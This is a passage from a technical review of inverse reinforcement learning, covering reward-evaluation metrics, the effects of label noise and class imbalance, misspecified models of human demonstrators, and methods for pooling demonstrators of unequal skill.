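where π* is optimal for the true reward and π̂ for the inferred one. Dividing by max J − min J puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

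Regret depends on the mix of situations in the test, just as EPIC depends on coverage. The driver's inferred reward leads a car to maintain its speed everywhere. If 5% of the test scenes have a pedestrian, the normalised regret is 0.05 / 1.95, or 2.6%. If half do, it is 33%.

Low regret in one environment is also weak evidence of low regret in others. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent whose inferred reward ranks A first but puts C above B. When A is available, the agent chooses it and has zero regret. When A is unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's least favourite. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) argues that, for noisily rational behaviour, many different rewards give correct differences in value between policies if the dynamics and discount factor stay fixed, so recovering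 the exact reward matters mainly when one of these changes.

A policy may perform well for reasons other than the final reward. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), a policy and a reward are trained together, and the reward is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of AIRL in a maze where an agent must get around a wall. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 achieved with the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same two inferred rewards scored −27 and −31. The rewards were apparently adequate on the paths the original policies took and wrong elsewhere. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues find that retraining can also fail in this way with preference-based methods. The severity of these failures can depend on the composition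 of the trajectory data, so retraining from scratch is an especially relevant test for uneven datasets.

Regret can also overstate the error in an inferred reward. If the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise a good reward, regret will be high even though the reward is not at fault. A distance between rewards avoids this problem because it needs no training run. The most informative studies therefore report both regret and a distance.

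### Classification and rank measures

A reward can also serve as a classifier, for instance by flagging a robot's episodes as failures when their inferred return falls below a threshold. Recall is the share of true failures that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that really are failures. If s is the share of failures in the test data, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate among successes, then

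precision = s r / (s r + (1 − s) f).

If a classifier based on the inferred reward detects failures with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, its precision is 0.75 when half of the test episodes are failures and 0.14 when 5% are, even though the reward is the same. Accuracy is even less helpful, because at 5% failures this classifier is right 71% of the time, while one that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

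Errors in the test labels distort these measures too. Suppose an annotator labels 2% of the successes as failures. Out of 1,000 episodes, 50 are real failures and 19 are mislabeled successes. The classifier flags 45 of the real failures and about 6 of the mislabeled successes, so its measured recall drops from 0.90 to 0.73.

Rank measures do without a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and it does not depend on the class shares. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a variant that allows for ties, tau-b, to compare a reward's ranking with a person's:

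τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P and Q are the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite order, X₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A full human ranking causes no problem. But if the only ground truth is "success" or "failure", all pairs within a class are ties, and even a flawless reward cannot reach a tau-b of 1. Among n episodes with a share p of failures, about n²p(1 − p) of the n²/2 pairs contain one success and one failure. A reward that orders all of these correctly and has no ties scores √(2p(1 − p)). The maximum is therefore 0.71 for balanced classes and 0.31 at 5% failures, so a tau-b of 0.30 could be mediocre on one dataset and nearly perfect on another.

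An average over all pairs can also hide errors at the highest rewards, where an optimiser will push the policy. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the rewards of language models, therefore also reports how closely the true and inferred rewards agree on which responses belong in the top 10%.

### A protocol for measuring the bias

To measure how much label noise or class imbalance harms an inferred reward, an experimenter needs a true reward to compare it against. This usually requires a simulation, in which the experimenter chooses a reward, computes a noisily rational policy for it, and samples demonstrations from that policy. A reward fitted to these clean demonstrations serves as a baseline. The baseline will have some error from the limited sample and from non-identifiability, so only the additional error in a reward fitted to corrupted demonstrations is due to the noise or imbalance.

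The next step is to corrupt copies of the data at known rates. Symmetric and one-sided errors need separate runs, because symmetric errors shrink a two-option preference, while one-sided errors can reverse it. Class shares should vary in two ways. Holding the total number of demonstrations fixed shows the effect of replacing common cases with rare ones or the reverse. Holding the number of rare cases fixed and adding common ones shows whether the common ones do harm by themselves. Testing combinations of noise rates and class shares is also useful, because reweighting the rare class gives its false labels more weight too.

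The test data must stay clean and keep the same class shares in every run. Otherwise precision, tau-b and regret will change even if the reward does not. Results should be reported for each class alongside the average, as the driving example shows. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports the correlation with the true reward separately for states that a task visits and states it does not. It also tests policies under altered dynamics and expresses their return as a fraction of the best possible return.

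Repeated runs with different random seeds separate bias from chance. With 100 choices from the faulty logger, the estimated gap has a mean of 1.52 and a standard error of 0.26, so a single run could easily give 1.2 or 1.9. The mean of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.06, so the shortfall from the true gap of 2.20 is clearly not due to chance. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 choices shows that more data would remove almost none of the error.

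A simulated demonstrator follows the assumed model of behaviour, but real people may not. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differs detectably from data generated from the standard models. The protocol therefore measures only the effect of the corruption, and the total error on human data is likely to be larger.

### When no true reward is known

Outside simulations and benchmarks, researchers rarely have a true reward to compare with. One substitute is a proxy fitted to a large, carefully collected set of human judgements. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within ε of the true reward, an inferred reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε, though ε is hard to know.

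Gleave and colleagues also suggest clustering rewards from different methods or datasets, arguing that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the errors are independent. But if the methods all train on the same mislabelled trips, they may well produce the same wrong reward.

Human rankings of a few trajectories offer a more direct check. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. Their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies rose by 41% when they could see each reward's tau-b agreement with a set of human preferences. Errors in the rankings make the check less reliable, so the rankings should come from people who did not produce the training labels.

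Bayesian IRL can also show how much ambiguity the data leave about the reward. It updates a prior distribution over rewards to a posterior, and a wider posterior means more ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained an "expert" copy of a baseline model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Both models then continued the same prompts by about 20 tokens, and the expert's continuation in each pair counted as the better one.

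The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's frozen text representation. As in the two-option examples, the probability that the expert's continuation is preferred is a logistic function of the reward difference. Bou and colleagues approximated the posterior by an independent normal distribution for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They measured the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which for independent weights is the sum of their log variances.

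For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the expert's text got the higher reward, fell slightly, from 0.760 to 0.752. AUROC for telling toxic from non-toxic texts rose from 0.795 to 0.832, and it reached 0.916 with the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

The policy test gave the clearest evidence of improvement. A model trained on the reward from round one avoided toxic words by breaking off into meaningless fragments. When trained on the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the original classifier.

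The log-determinant fell by 701, but that fall is spread over 2,048 weights, one for each number Llama-3.2-1B uses to represent text, so the typical standard deviation shrank by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the data came in one batch or five, so any extra narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation. Only the additional data would be evidence about the reward.

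### Narrow and wrong

A narrow posterior can be wrong when labels are biased. The map-matching software that assigned half of all highway trips to the frontage road turned a true gap of 2.20 into an inferred −0.20. With a weak prior and 100 trips, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.20, and the driver's preference looks uncertain. With 10,000 trips, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the 95% interval runs from −0.24 to −0.16, so the analyst is practically certain that the driver prefers the frontage road.

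The faulty record gives a narrower posterior than a correct one would. In a logit model, each choice contributes information q(1 − q), where q is the fitted probability. This information is 0.25 at the recorded share of 45% and 0.09 at the true share of 90%, so 10,000 correct labels would give a posterior standard deviation of 0.033.

Bou and colleagues treat a widening posterior as a warning of conflicting data or a misspecified reward. Consistently wrong labels may not widen it, because they do not conflict with one another. Their framework also flags unfamiliar inputs. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the posterior variance identified the affected texts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. This check may miss the mislabelled highway trips, because those trips are familiar inputs. Training a policy on the inferred reward would be a stronger test, but in the toxicity experiments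 the same classifier trained the expert and supplied the ground truth, so an error in the classifier could go unnoticed.

The posterior better reflects the uncertainty about the reward if the model includes possible label errors. If the analyst allows for the software misassigning up to half of the highway trips, the recorded 45% is compatible with any gap between −0.20 and 2.20, and recording more trips the same way will not narrow that range. A random sample of 200 trips with verified labels would, on its own, put the gap at about 2.20 with a standard error of 0.24.

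## Gridworlds and Lunar Lander: the cost of a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator

Even an error-free log can mislead if the person does not choose the way the analyst assumes. A distracted driver who picks a road at random on 20% of trips leaves the same record as the faulty logger did, so the inferred gap again shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this mismatch behavioural misspecification. The fit still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

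No model of human behaviour will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Two research groups have proved theorems on this whose conclusions seem to contradict each other.

### A tiny deviation with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare the policy a person follows with the policy the analyst assumes, which is usually noisily rational. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the log of the ratio between the action's true probability and its probability under the assumed policy. It is zero only if the two policies agree. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̃.

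Their first theorem is a discouraging result about tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any such task, any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose KL divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every situation, but for whom maximum likelihood gives a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This demonstrator's probability density also has a peak at every action in the dataset.

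A version of their example shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. If θ is near 0, the reward favours low numbers, and if θ is near 1, it favours high ones. The person is noisily rational with one exception: when θ is below 0.001, a tiny window around 0.99 has a billion times the probability density it should. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, only 0.06% of the person's choices fall in it, and the KL divergence is about 0.01. Suppose the only recorded choice is 0.99. An analyst who assumes ordinary noisy rationality infers that θ is near 1, but one who knew about the window would infer that θ is near 0, because only people with a very low θ have this quirk.

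The person's choice falls in the window about once in 1,700 times, so a record of only such choices would be very unusual. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it places the deviation exactly on the recorded actions, and they doubt it would occur in practice. The theorem still establishes that a small divergence guarantees nothing by itself.

### A bound on the error

Their second theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Imagine plotting the log-probability of an action against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. This rules out flat stretches, where many rewards fit equally well, and it rules out second peaks. On average over datasets, the error then obeys

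‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the parameter with the lowest average −log(probability). At the true parameter, the model's average is higher than a perfect model's by the KL divergence. No parameter can give a lower average than the perfect model, so the fitted parameter's average is below the true parameter's by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a parameter at distance x from the fitted one has an average at least cx²/2 higher. So if the true parameter is at distance x, cx²/2 cannot exceed the KL divergence.

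For the distracted driver, the model predicts 90% highway trips at the true gap, but the actual share is 82%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.029. With two options, the curvature is P(A) × P(B), which is at least 0.09 between gaps of 1.52 and 2.20. The upper bound on the error is therefore 0.81, and the actual error is 0.68. Hong and colleagues assume the curvature condition for both the person's policy and the model. The distracted driver's policy violates it because the chance of taking the wrong road levels off at 10% however strong the preference is. However, the argument above requires the condition only for the model.

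Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the permitted error requires reducing the model's divergence to a quarter. The bound also weakens when preferences are strong. If gaps can be as large as 5, c falls to 0.007, and the same divergence of 0.029 allows an error of about 3.

Hong and colleagues think that many natural policies satisfy the condition, because if a higher θ makes an action less attractive, an even higher θ should not make it attractive again. But they give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6 and a poor choice in between.

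They then apply the bound to two familiar human errors: a wrong belief about how the environment responds to actions, and myopia, which they model as a discount factor that is too low. In both cases the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the error, but the constants are very large. In their own gridworld, which has five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a top reward of 3, the constant for wrong beliefs is 75,000. The result guarantees that the divergence disappears as the model improves, but it doesn't help much in predicting how large the divergence will be for a given mistake.

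### Tests with simulated and human players

The gridworld experiments used three maps of 8 by 4 squares with walls and lava. The agent could cross to a goal worth θ = 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The analyst knew everything except θ and tried 64 values for it between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often the demonstrator would visit each square, so there was no sampling error.

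Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal when the route was too dangerous. An analyst who assumes they knew the risk would overestimate the goal's value. Others were myopic and settled for the waypoint, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is. As either bias grew from zero, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence. On one map, the reward error rose especially fast as the belief about slipping got worse, but so did the divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

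Lunar Lander is a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down on a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values. The researchers drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations each for every condition. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters accelerate the craft, and others were only partly trained. Small divergences were again associated with small reward errors.

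For the human test, Hong and colleagues simplified the controls, recorded ten people and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They then treated the imitation policy as the true demonstrator and gave the analyst a series of models, each a different mixture of that policy and a near-optimal one. The reward error fell as the imitation policy's share of the mixture increased.

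This is weaker evidence about people than it may seem. The series ends with the exactly correct model, so the error had to become small at that end. The test does show that the error did not jump on the way there. Each experiment also had only one unknown number in the reward, and a reward with thousands of free values can go wrong in many more ways.

### The worst case over all rewards

Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward and measure errors by STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank policies. They call an assumed model of behaviour ε-robust to some other behaviour if any reward fitted to that behaviour is within ε of the truth, whatever the true reward is. The model must also be able to explain everything the demonstrator might do, and rewards fitted with it must stay within ε of the truth when the model is correct. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse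 Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), used a cruder standard under which two rewards were either equivalent or not.

Skalse and Abate prove that this robustness holds for the noisily rational model if and only if the person behaves as a noisily rational person would with a reward at most ε from the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind about its experts and proves that the learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. However, Skalse and Abate show that several plausible kinds of mistake do not resemble the effect of a slightly different reward.

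They first show that no continuous model of behaviour, including the noisily rational one, is ε-robust to changes in the observed policy for any ε below 1, however small the changes are. For example, if one person chooses A over B 51% of the time and another does so 49% of the time, the inferred reward gaps between A and B are +0.04 and −0.04. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, so their distance is 1, the maximum. Mislabelling about 4% of the first person's As as Bs is enough to make their record match the second person's.

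If we know that the person's preferences are neither very faint nor overwhelming, then in a finite environment, rewards that are far apart lead to policies that differ by at least some minimum amount. Sufficiently small errors in the policy therefore do not cause large errors in the inferred reward. Requiring rewards to have a certain length does not give this guarantee, because potential shaping can make a reward longer without affecting behaviour.

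A wrong discount factor is more troublesome. Suppose a traveller can go directly to a destination or stop at a café on the way, and we add 990 to the reward for entering the café and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. A traveller with a discount factor of 0.99 has no reason to change plans, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. The same is true if we reverse both signs. But with a discount factor of 0.98, the original change raises the value of the detour by 10, and the reversed change lowers it by 10.

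An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 sees identical behaviour under both rewards, so cannot infer a reward close to both. Larger sums produce the same conflict for factors of 0.99 and 0.9899. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst-case distance is at least 0.5 for any mismatch in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. Estimates of human discount rates vary widely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, in which case no single factor is correct.

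They prove the same limit for wrong beliefs about the environment. On a slippery grid, for example, an attempt to move right might go right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal, with the opposite values for moves to the left. The averages are equal, so both rewards produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid with no slipping, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

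The inverse temperature β is an exception, because assuming the wrong β for a single demonstrator only multiplies the reward by a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the same rule, provided the rescaled reward stays within the permitted range. A wrong β can do more harm if the analyst fixes the reward's scale in advance or pools people with different noise levels. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated comparisons by a short-sighted person and found that estimating β gave better rewards than fixing it at 1.

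### Where the conclusions conflict

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the more optimistic paper by Hong and colleagues. Two rewards can be a small straight-line distance apart and still rank policies in opposite orders. The paper assumes that one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real applications. Strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that the paper leaves mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations to some degree.

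The choice of distance matters for the person who chooses A 51% of the time. Mistaking this person for the one who chooses A 49% of the time changes the gap by only 0.08, in line with the optimistic bound, but reverses the ranking. A robot that acts on the reversed ranking loses only 0.04 per choice. STARC nevertheless gives the maximum distance because it measures errors relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, which is tiny here. The two results are consistent in this case, and the error matters less to an analyst who cares about absolute losses than to one who needs to know which option the person prefers.

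Hong and colleagues report that the reward error vanishes as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, while Skalse and Abate report that the worst-case error stays at 0.5 or more. Despite the apparent contradiction, both can be right because they allow different sets of rewards. Potential shaping leaves the likelihood unchanged, so in that direction the curvature c is zero and the optimistic bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming a unique best fit. In their gridworld only the value of the goal can vary, so values like the café's +990 and −1,000 can't arise.

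The remaining disagreement is about which assumptions suit real applications. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few well-chosen features, as in the taxi study, the data may determine the weights well enough for the optimistic bound to be useful. If a neural network or a table gives every state and action its own reward, the flat directions usually exist. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. They also suggest that an algorithm that favors simple rewards might do well if the true reward is probably simple. Under their definition, a model is fragile even if only one pair of rewards causes trouble, so fragility does not show how often an ordinary dataset would lead to a large error.

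### Random slips and systematic biases

The noisily rational model already accounts for random mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate on how much other error the model can tolerate. With enough data, the model identifies the correct optimal policies only for people who take the best actions most often. This includes the distracted driver, but not someone whose bias makes them usually choose a worse action. Even the reward inferred from the distracted driver may mislead a robot in a new environment, where the shrunken gaps can add up to a preference for the wrong plan.

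In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. Their main tests used 20 small random environments and 64 candidate rewards, and measured how much probability Bayesian inference gave to the true reward. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the noisily rational model.

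When the model of the demonstrator was correct, most of the biases made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In the driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals that preference.

### Learning the biases from data

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that, without further assumptions, no amount of behaviour is enough to learn both the reward and the bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. For any reward, there is a planner (a process that turns a reward into behaviour) that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, so every reward fits the data perfectly. A person who maximises a reward also behaves exactly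 like one who minimises its negative.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, since the negated reward with a minimising planner is hardly more complicated than the original pair. More data of the same kind does not help either. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work or may enjoy writing through the night, and the behaviour alone fits both explanations.

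Shah and colleagues therefore tried two extra assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, so the method learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer rewards in others. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the method needs no known rewards and first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent.

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. There were 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the first method knew the reward for 7,000 of them. The demonstrators had no bias or one of five. Naive hyperbolic discounters gave in to nearby temptations, while sophisticated ones foresaw them and took detours. Myopic demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead, and the others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each type came in two versions, one without noise and one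 with Boltzmann noise, which makes the design a direct comparison of systematic and random errors. The scores are the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal plan based on the inferred reward would earn:

| Demonstrator's bias | Assumed optimal: no noise | Assumed optimal: noise | Assumed Boltzmann: no noise | Assumed Boltzmann: noise | Learned from known rewards: no noise | Learned from known rewards: noise |
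| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.3 | 8.5 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 87.5 | 51.5 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 90.8 | 81.0 | 95.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 7.0 | 70.7 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 86.7 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 91.2 |

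When the model assumed an optimal demonstrator, each bias lowered the score by at most five points without noise, while noise alone lowered it by almost 79. The biases had a larger effect once the model allowed for noise. Scores were 13 to 16 points lower for noisy hyperbolic discounters than for the unbiased noisy demonstrator, and learning the planner from known rewards recovered all of those points. Assuming noise where there was none also lowered the score for the unbiased demonstrator by about 13 points.

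The scoring penalizes biases only lightly. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming the demonstrator is optimal works well without noise because most biased demonstrators still end up on the best square. A planner can score highly if the inferred reward identifies that square, even if the rest of the reward is wrong.

Learning the planner also lowered scores, because all the methods in the table used a neural network that only approximates planning. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The method without known rewards averaged 86.4% over all twelve demonstrators, but only 2.6% when the planner did not start out close to optimal. Without that starting point, the algorithm had little information about which reward was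 right.

Schwarzer and colleagues did not use the planner. They trained a network on tasks with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour. With 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, the network scored close to the maximum on the same grids for every type of demonstrator. They then tested the approach on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 reward-labelled states. In some demonstrations the arm took random actions with a set probability. In others it consistently reached for the wrong place, which in the extreme case was the mirror image of the goal.

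The network performed well under heavy random noise, but substantially better with systematic errors that it could learn to reverse. If the arm always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, a single demonstration is enough to locate the goal. Random actions remove information that only more demonstrations can replace. In the hardest reaching test, the arm circled a wrong position. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 93% of the initial distance to the goal, compared with 96% for policies trained on the true reward. The standard imitation methods, including adversarial IRL, ended no closer to the goal than they started.

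These results depend on having many correct reward labels and on new demonstrators making the same kinds of errors as those in the training data. On a pick-and-place task, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the researchers cut the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere a policy might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit. All the labels came from the simulator, so they had no errors. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with rewards estimated from human annotations or preferences.

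## Demonstrators of unequal skill: gridworlds, games and arithmetic tools

Few datasets include the known rewards that Schwarzer and colleagues relied on, but many record who produced each demonstration. Standard IRL ignores that information and treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert.

### The average demonstrator

Because MaxEnt IRL matches the average feature counts in the data, its fitted policy earns exactly what the demonstrators earned on average, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove this for demonstrators who all supply the same number of trajectories. If demonstrator i supplies nᵢ of the n trajectories and earns a true return of Jᵢ, the same argument gives

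return of the fitted policy = Σ (nᵢ / n) Jᵢ.

Each person's influence equals their share of the recordings, whatever their skill.

Suppose a highway trip earns a reward of 2.20 and a frontage-road trip earns nothing. A skilled driver takes the highway on 90% of trips and averages 1.98, while a novice who overestimates its traffic takes it on 30% and averages 0.66. If both drivers record the same number of trips, the fitted policy takes the highway 60% of the time and earns 1.32 on average. If the novice records three times as many trips as the skilled driver, the highway's share falls to 45% and the average return to 0.99. The inferred reward gap between the roads drops from 0.41 to −0.20, compared with a true gap of 2.20. It becomes negative once the novice supplies more than two-thirds of the trips.

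A robot can always choose the road with the higher inferred reward rather than copy the noise in the fitted policy. With an inferred reward gap of 0.41, it always takes the highway and outperforms both drivers, but with a gap of −0.20, it never takes the highway and performs worse than both. Pooling therefore does the most harm when the people who supply most of the data share a bias.

Giving each driver equal weight would restore the gap of 0.41, but it would not help if the dataset had three novices for every skilled driver. A better weighting has to reflect skill, which raters can indicate with confidence scores or an algorithm can try to infer from the demonstrations.

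### Estimating each person's precision and bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, takes the second route. It gives each demonstrator i two parameters in addition to the shared reward weights w. The precision βᵢ is the inverse temperature from the noisily rational model, so a low value means frequent random slips. The bias bᵢ is an error in the weights, so the demonstrator acts on w + bᵢ. The novice who overestimates the highway's traffic has a negative bias on the highway feature. A driver with that bias and a high βᵢ would take the wrong road almost every time.

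The fit uses the same quantity as MaxEnt IRL, demonstrated feature counts minus predicted counts, but computes it separately for each person. Call this difference Δᵢ. The three gradients are

shared weights w: Σ βᵢ Δᵢ

bias bᵢ: βᵢ Δᵢ

precision βᵢ: (w + bᵢ) · Δᵢ.

The first update moves the shared reward towards explaining everyone's behaviour, giving more weight to precise demonstrators. The second adjusts one person's bias until the model matches that person's counts. The third compares the return the person achieved, measured by their own reward, with the return the model predicted. It raises their precision if they did better than predicted and lowers it if they did worse.

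These formulas omit nᵢ, the number of trajectories from demonstrator i. In the full likelihood, nᵢ multiplies each demonstrator's term, so demonstrators who provide more trajectories still have more influence on the shared weights.

The main difficulty is that the likelihood depends on a person's parameters only through the product βᵢ(w + bᵢ), a fact that Beliaev and Pedarsani use to derive the gradients. The data can determine that product but not how it divides into shared reward, bias and precision. With both precisions fixed at 1, the skilled driver's product is 2.20 and the novice's is ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85. The data can be fitted perfectly either by a shared gap of 2.20 with a large bias for the novice, or by a shared gap of −0.85 with a large bias for the skilled driver, in which case the novice would be treated as the expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge the extreme case where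 the shared reward is zero and each person has a separate one.

To discourage such solutions, the neural-network version of IRLEED penalises the squared size of the biases. For the two drivers, a very small penalty selects a shared gap of 0.68, halfway between 2.20 and −0.85. With enough data, this gap stays the same even if the novice records three times as many trips, so IRLEED can correct for unequal amounts of data, but it can't correct for unequal numbers of people in the same way. With three such novices and one skilled driver, the average of the four products is −0.09, and the penalty selects a reward that slightly favours the wrong road. The approach works best when people's biases roughly cancel.

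### Tests in gridworlds and games

Beliaev and Pedarsani used a gridworld whose reward had a separate weight for every square. They tested 121 combinations of precision and bias and repeated each one with 100 random seeds. Each combination had five simulated demonstrators, who supplied 40 trajectories apiece. Policies from IRLEED outperformed those from MaxEnt IRL by 30.3% on average.

The gain was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased. In one example with three rewarding corners, the demonstrators visited the top-left corner too often. MaxEnt IRL gave that corner too much reward, while IRLEED removed the excess. When the demonstrators were imprecise, both methods could do well, as one would expect if random errors average out.

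The simulated demonstrators suited IRLEED because they followed the model of behaviour it assumes. Beliaev and Pedarsani also drew the demonstrators' biases from a distribution centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out. Novices who all make the same mistake would be a harder test.

The next tests used Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Lunar Lander. Each condition used data from three simulated demonstrators and compared IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), an IRL method that represents reward and policy with a single neural network. When the demonstrators were both imprecise and biased, the average demonstrator in Lunar Lander earned 46% of the best one's return, while IQ earned 68% and IRLEED 128%. In Cartpole, the average demonstrator earned 58%, IQ 97% and IRLEED 155%. With clean data, the two methods performed almost equally.

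IQ also beat the average demonstrator, which would be impossible if it matched the feature counts exactly. Its neural network probably smooths out some of the random slips instead of reproducing them. The average-demonstrator result therefore holds exactly for MaxEnt IRL with fixed features, but is only a rough guide for methods that use neural networks.

For the Atari games Space Invaders and Qbert, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players:

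| Training data | Space Invaders: IQ | Space Invaders: IRLEED | Qbert: IQ | Qbert: IRLEED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Humans only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human recordings made almost no difference to IQ but raised IRLEED's scores by 18% and 16%. The humans were better players than the program, averaging 1,801 points in Space Invaders compared with its 1,285. Their recordings were less useful because they came from screenshots of web browsers, where the colours and frame rate differed from the simulator's. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of faulty recording, and it suggests that parameters meant for skill can also account for some differences between data sources. All the learned policies scored well below the players they learned from, and the averages come from only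 five seeds.

Such filtering had limits in a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Three policies, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216, each supplied 1,000 state-action pairs. IRLEED learned more from the mixture than IQ did, but less than it learned from the best policy's data alone.

Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the gridworld. In the Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Atari tests, the bias corrected the long-run values of actions, not the reward, so good scores there are evidence only about policies. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL, and they argue that a guarantee would need further assumptions.

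### Inferring skill from identity

One such assumption is that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, define a demonstrator's expertise as the share of their state-action pairs that come from an optimal policy. The rest come from a single suboptimal policy shared by all demonstrators. They train a classifier to predict who produced each pair, then use its predictions to infer which pairs are probably optimal.

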